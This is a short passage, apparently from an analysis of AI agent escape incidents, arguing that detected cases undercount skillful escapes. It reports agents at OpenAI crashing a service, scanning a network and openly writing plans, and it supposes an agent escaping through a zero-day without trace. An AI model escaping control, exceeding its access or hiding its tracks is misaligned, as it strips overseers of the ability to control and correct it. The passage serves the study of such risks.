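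The table includes only detected cases, and clumsy escapes are easier to detect than skillful ones. The agents at OpenAI crashed a service, scanned the network and wrote openly about their plans, and OpenAI still needed weeks to understand what they were doing. An agent that used a single zero-day and left no trace would not be in the table, so the large share of simple failures is weak evidence that zero-day escapes are rare.
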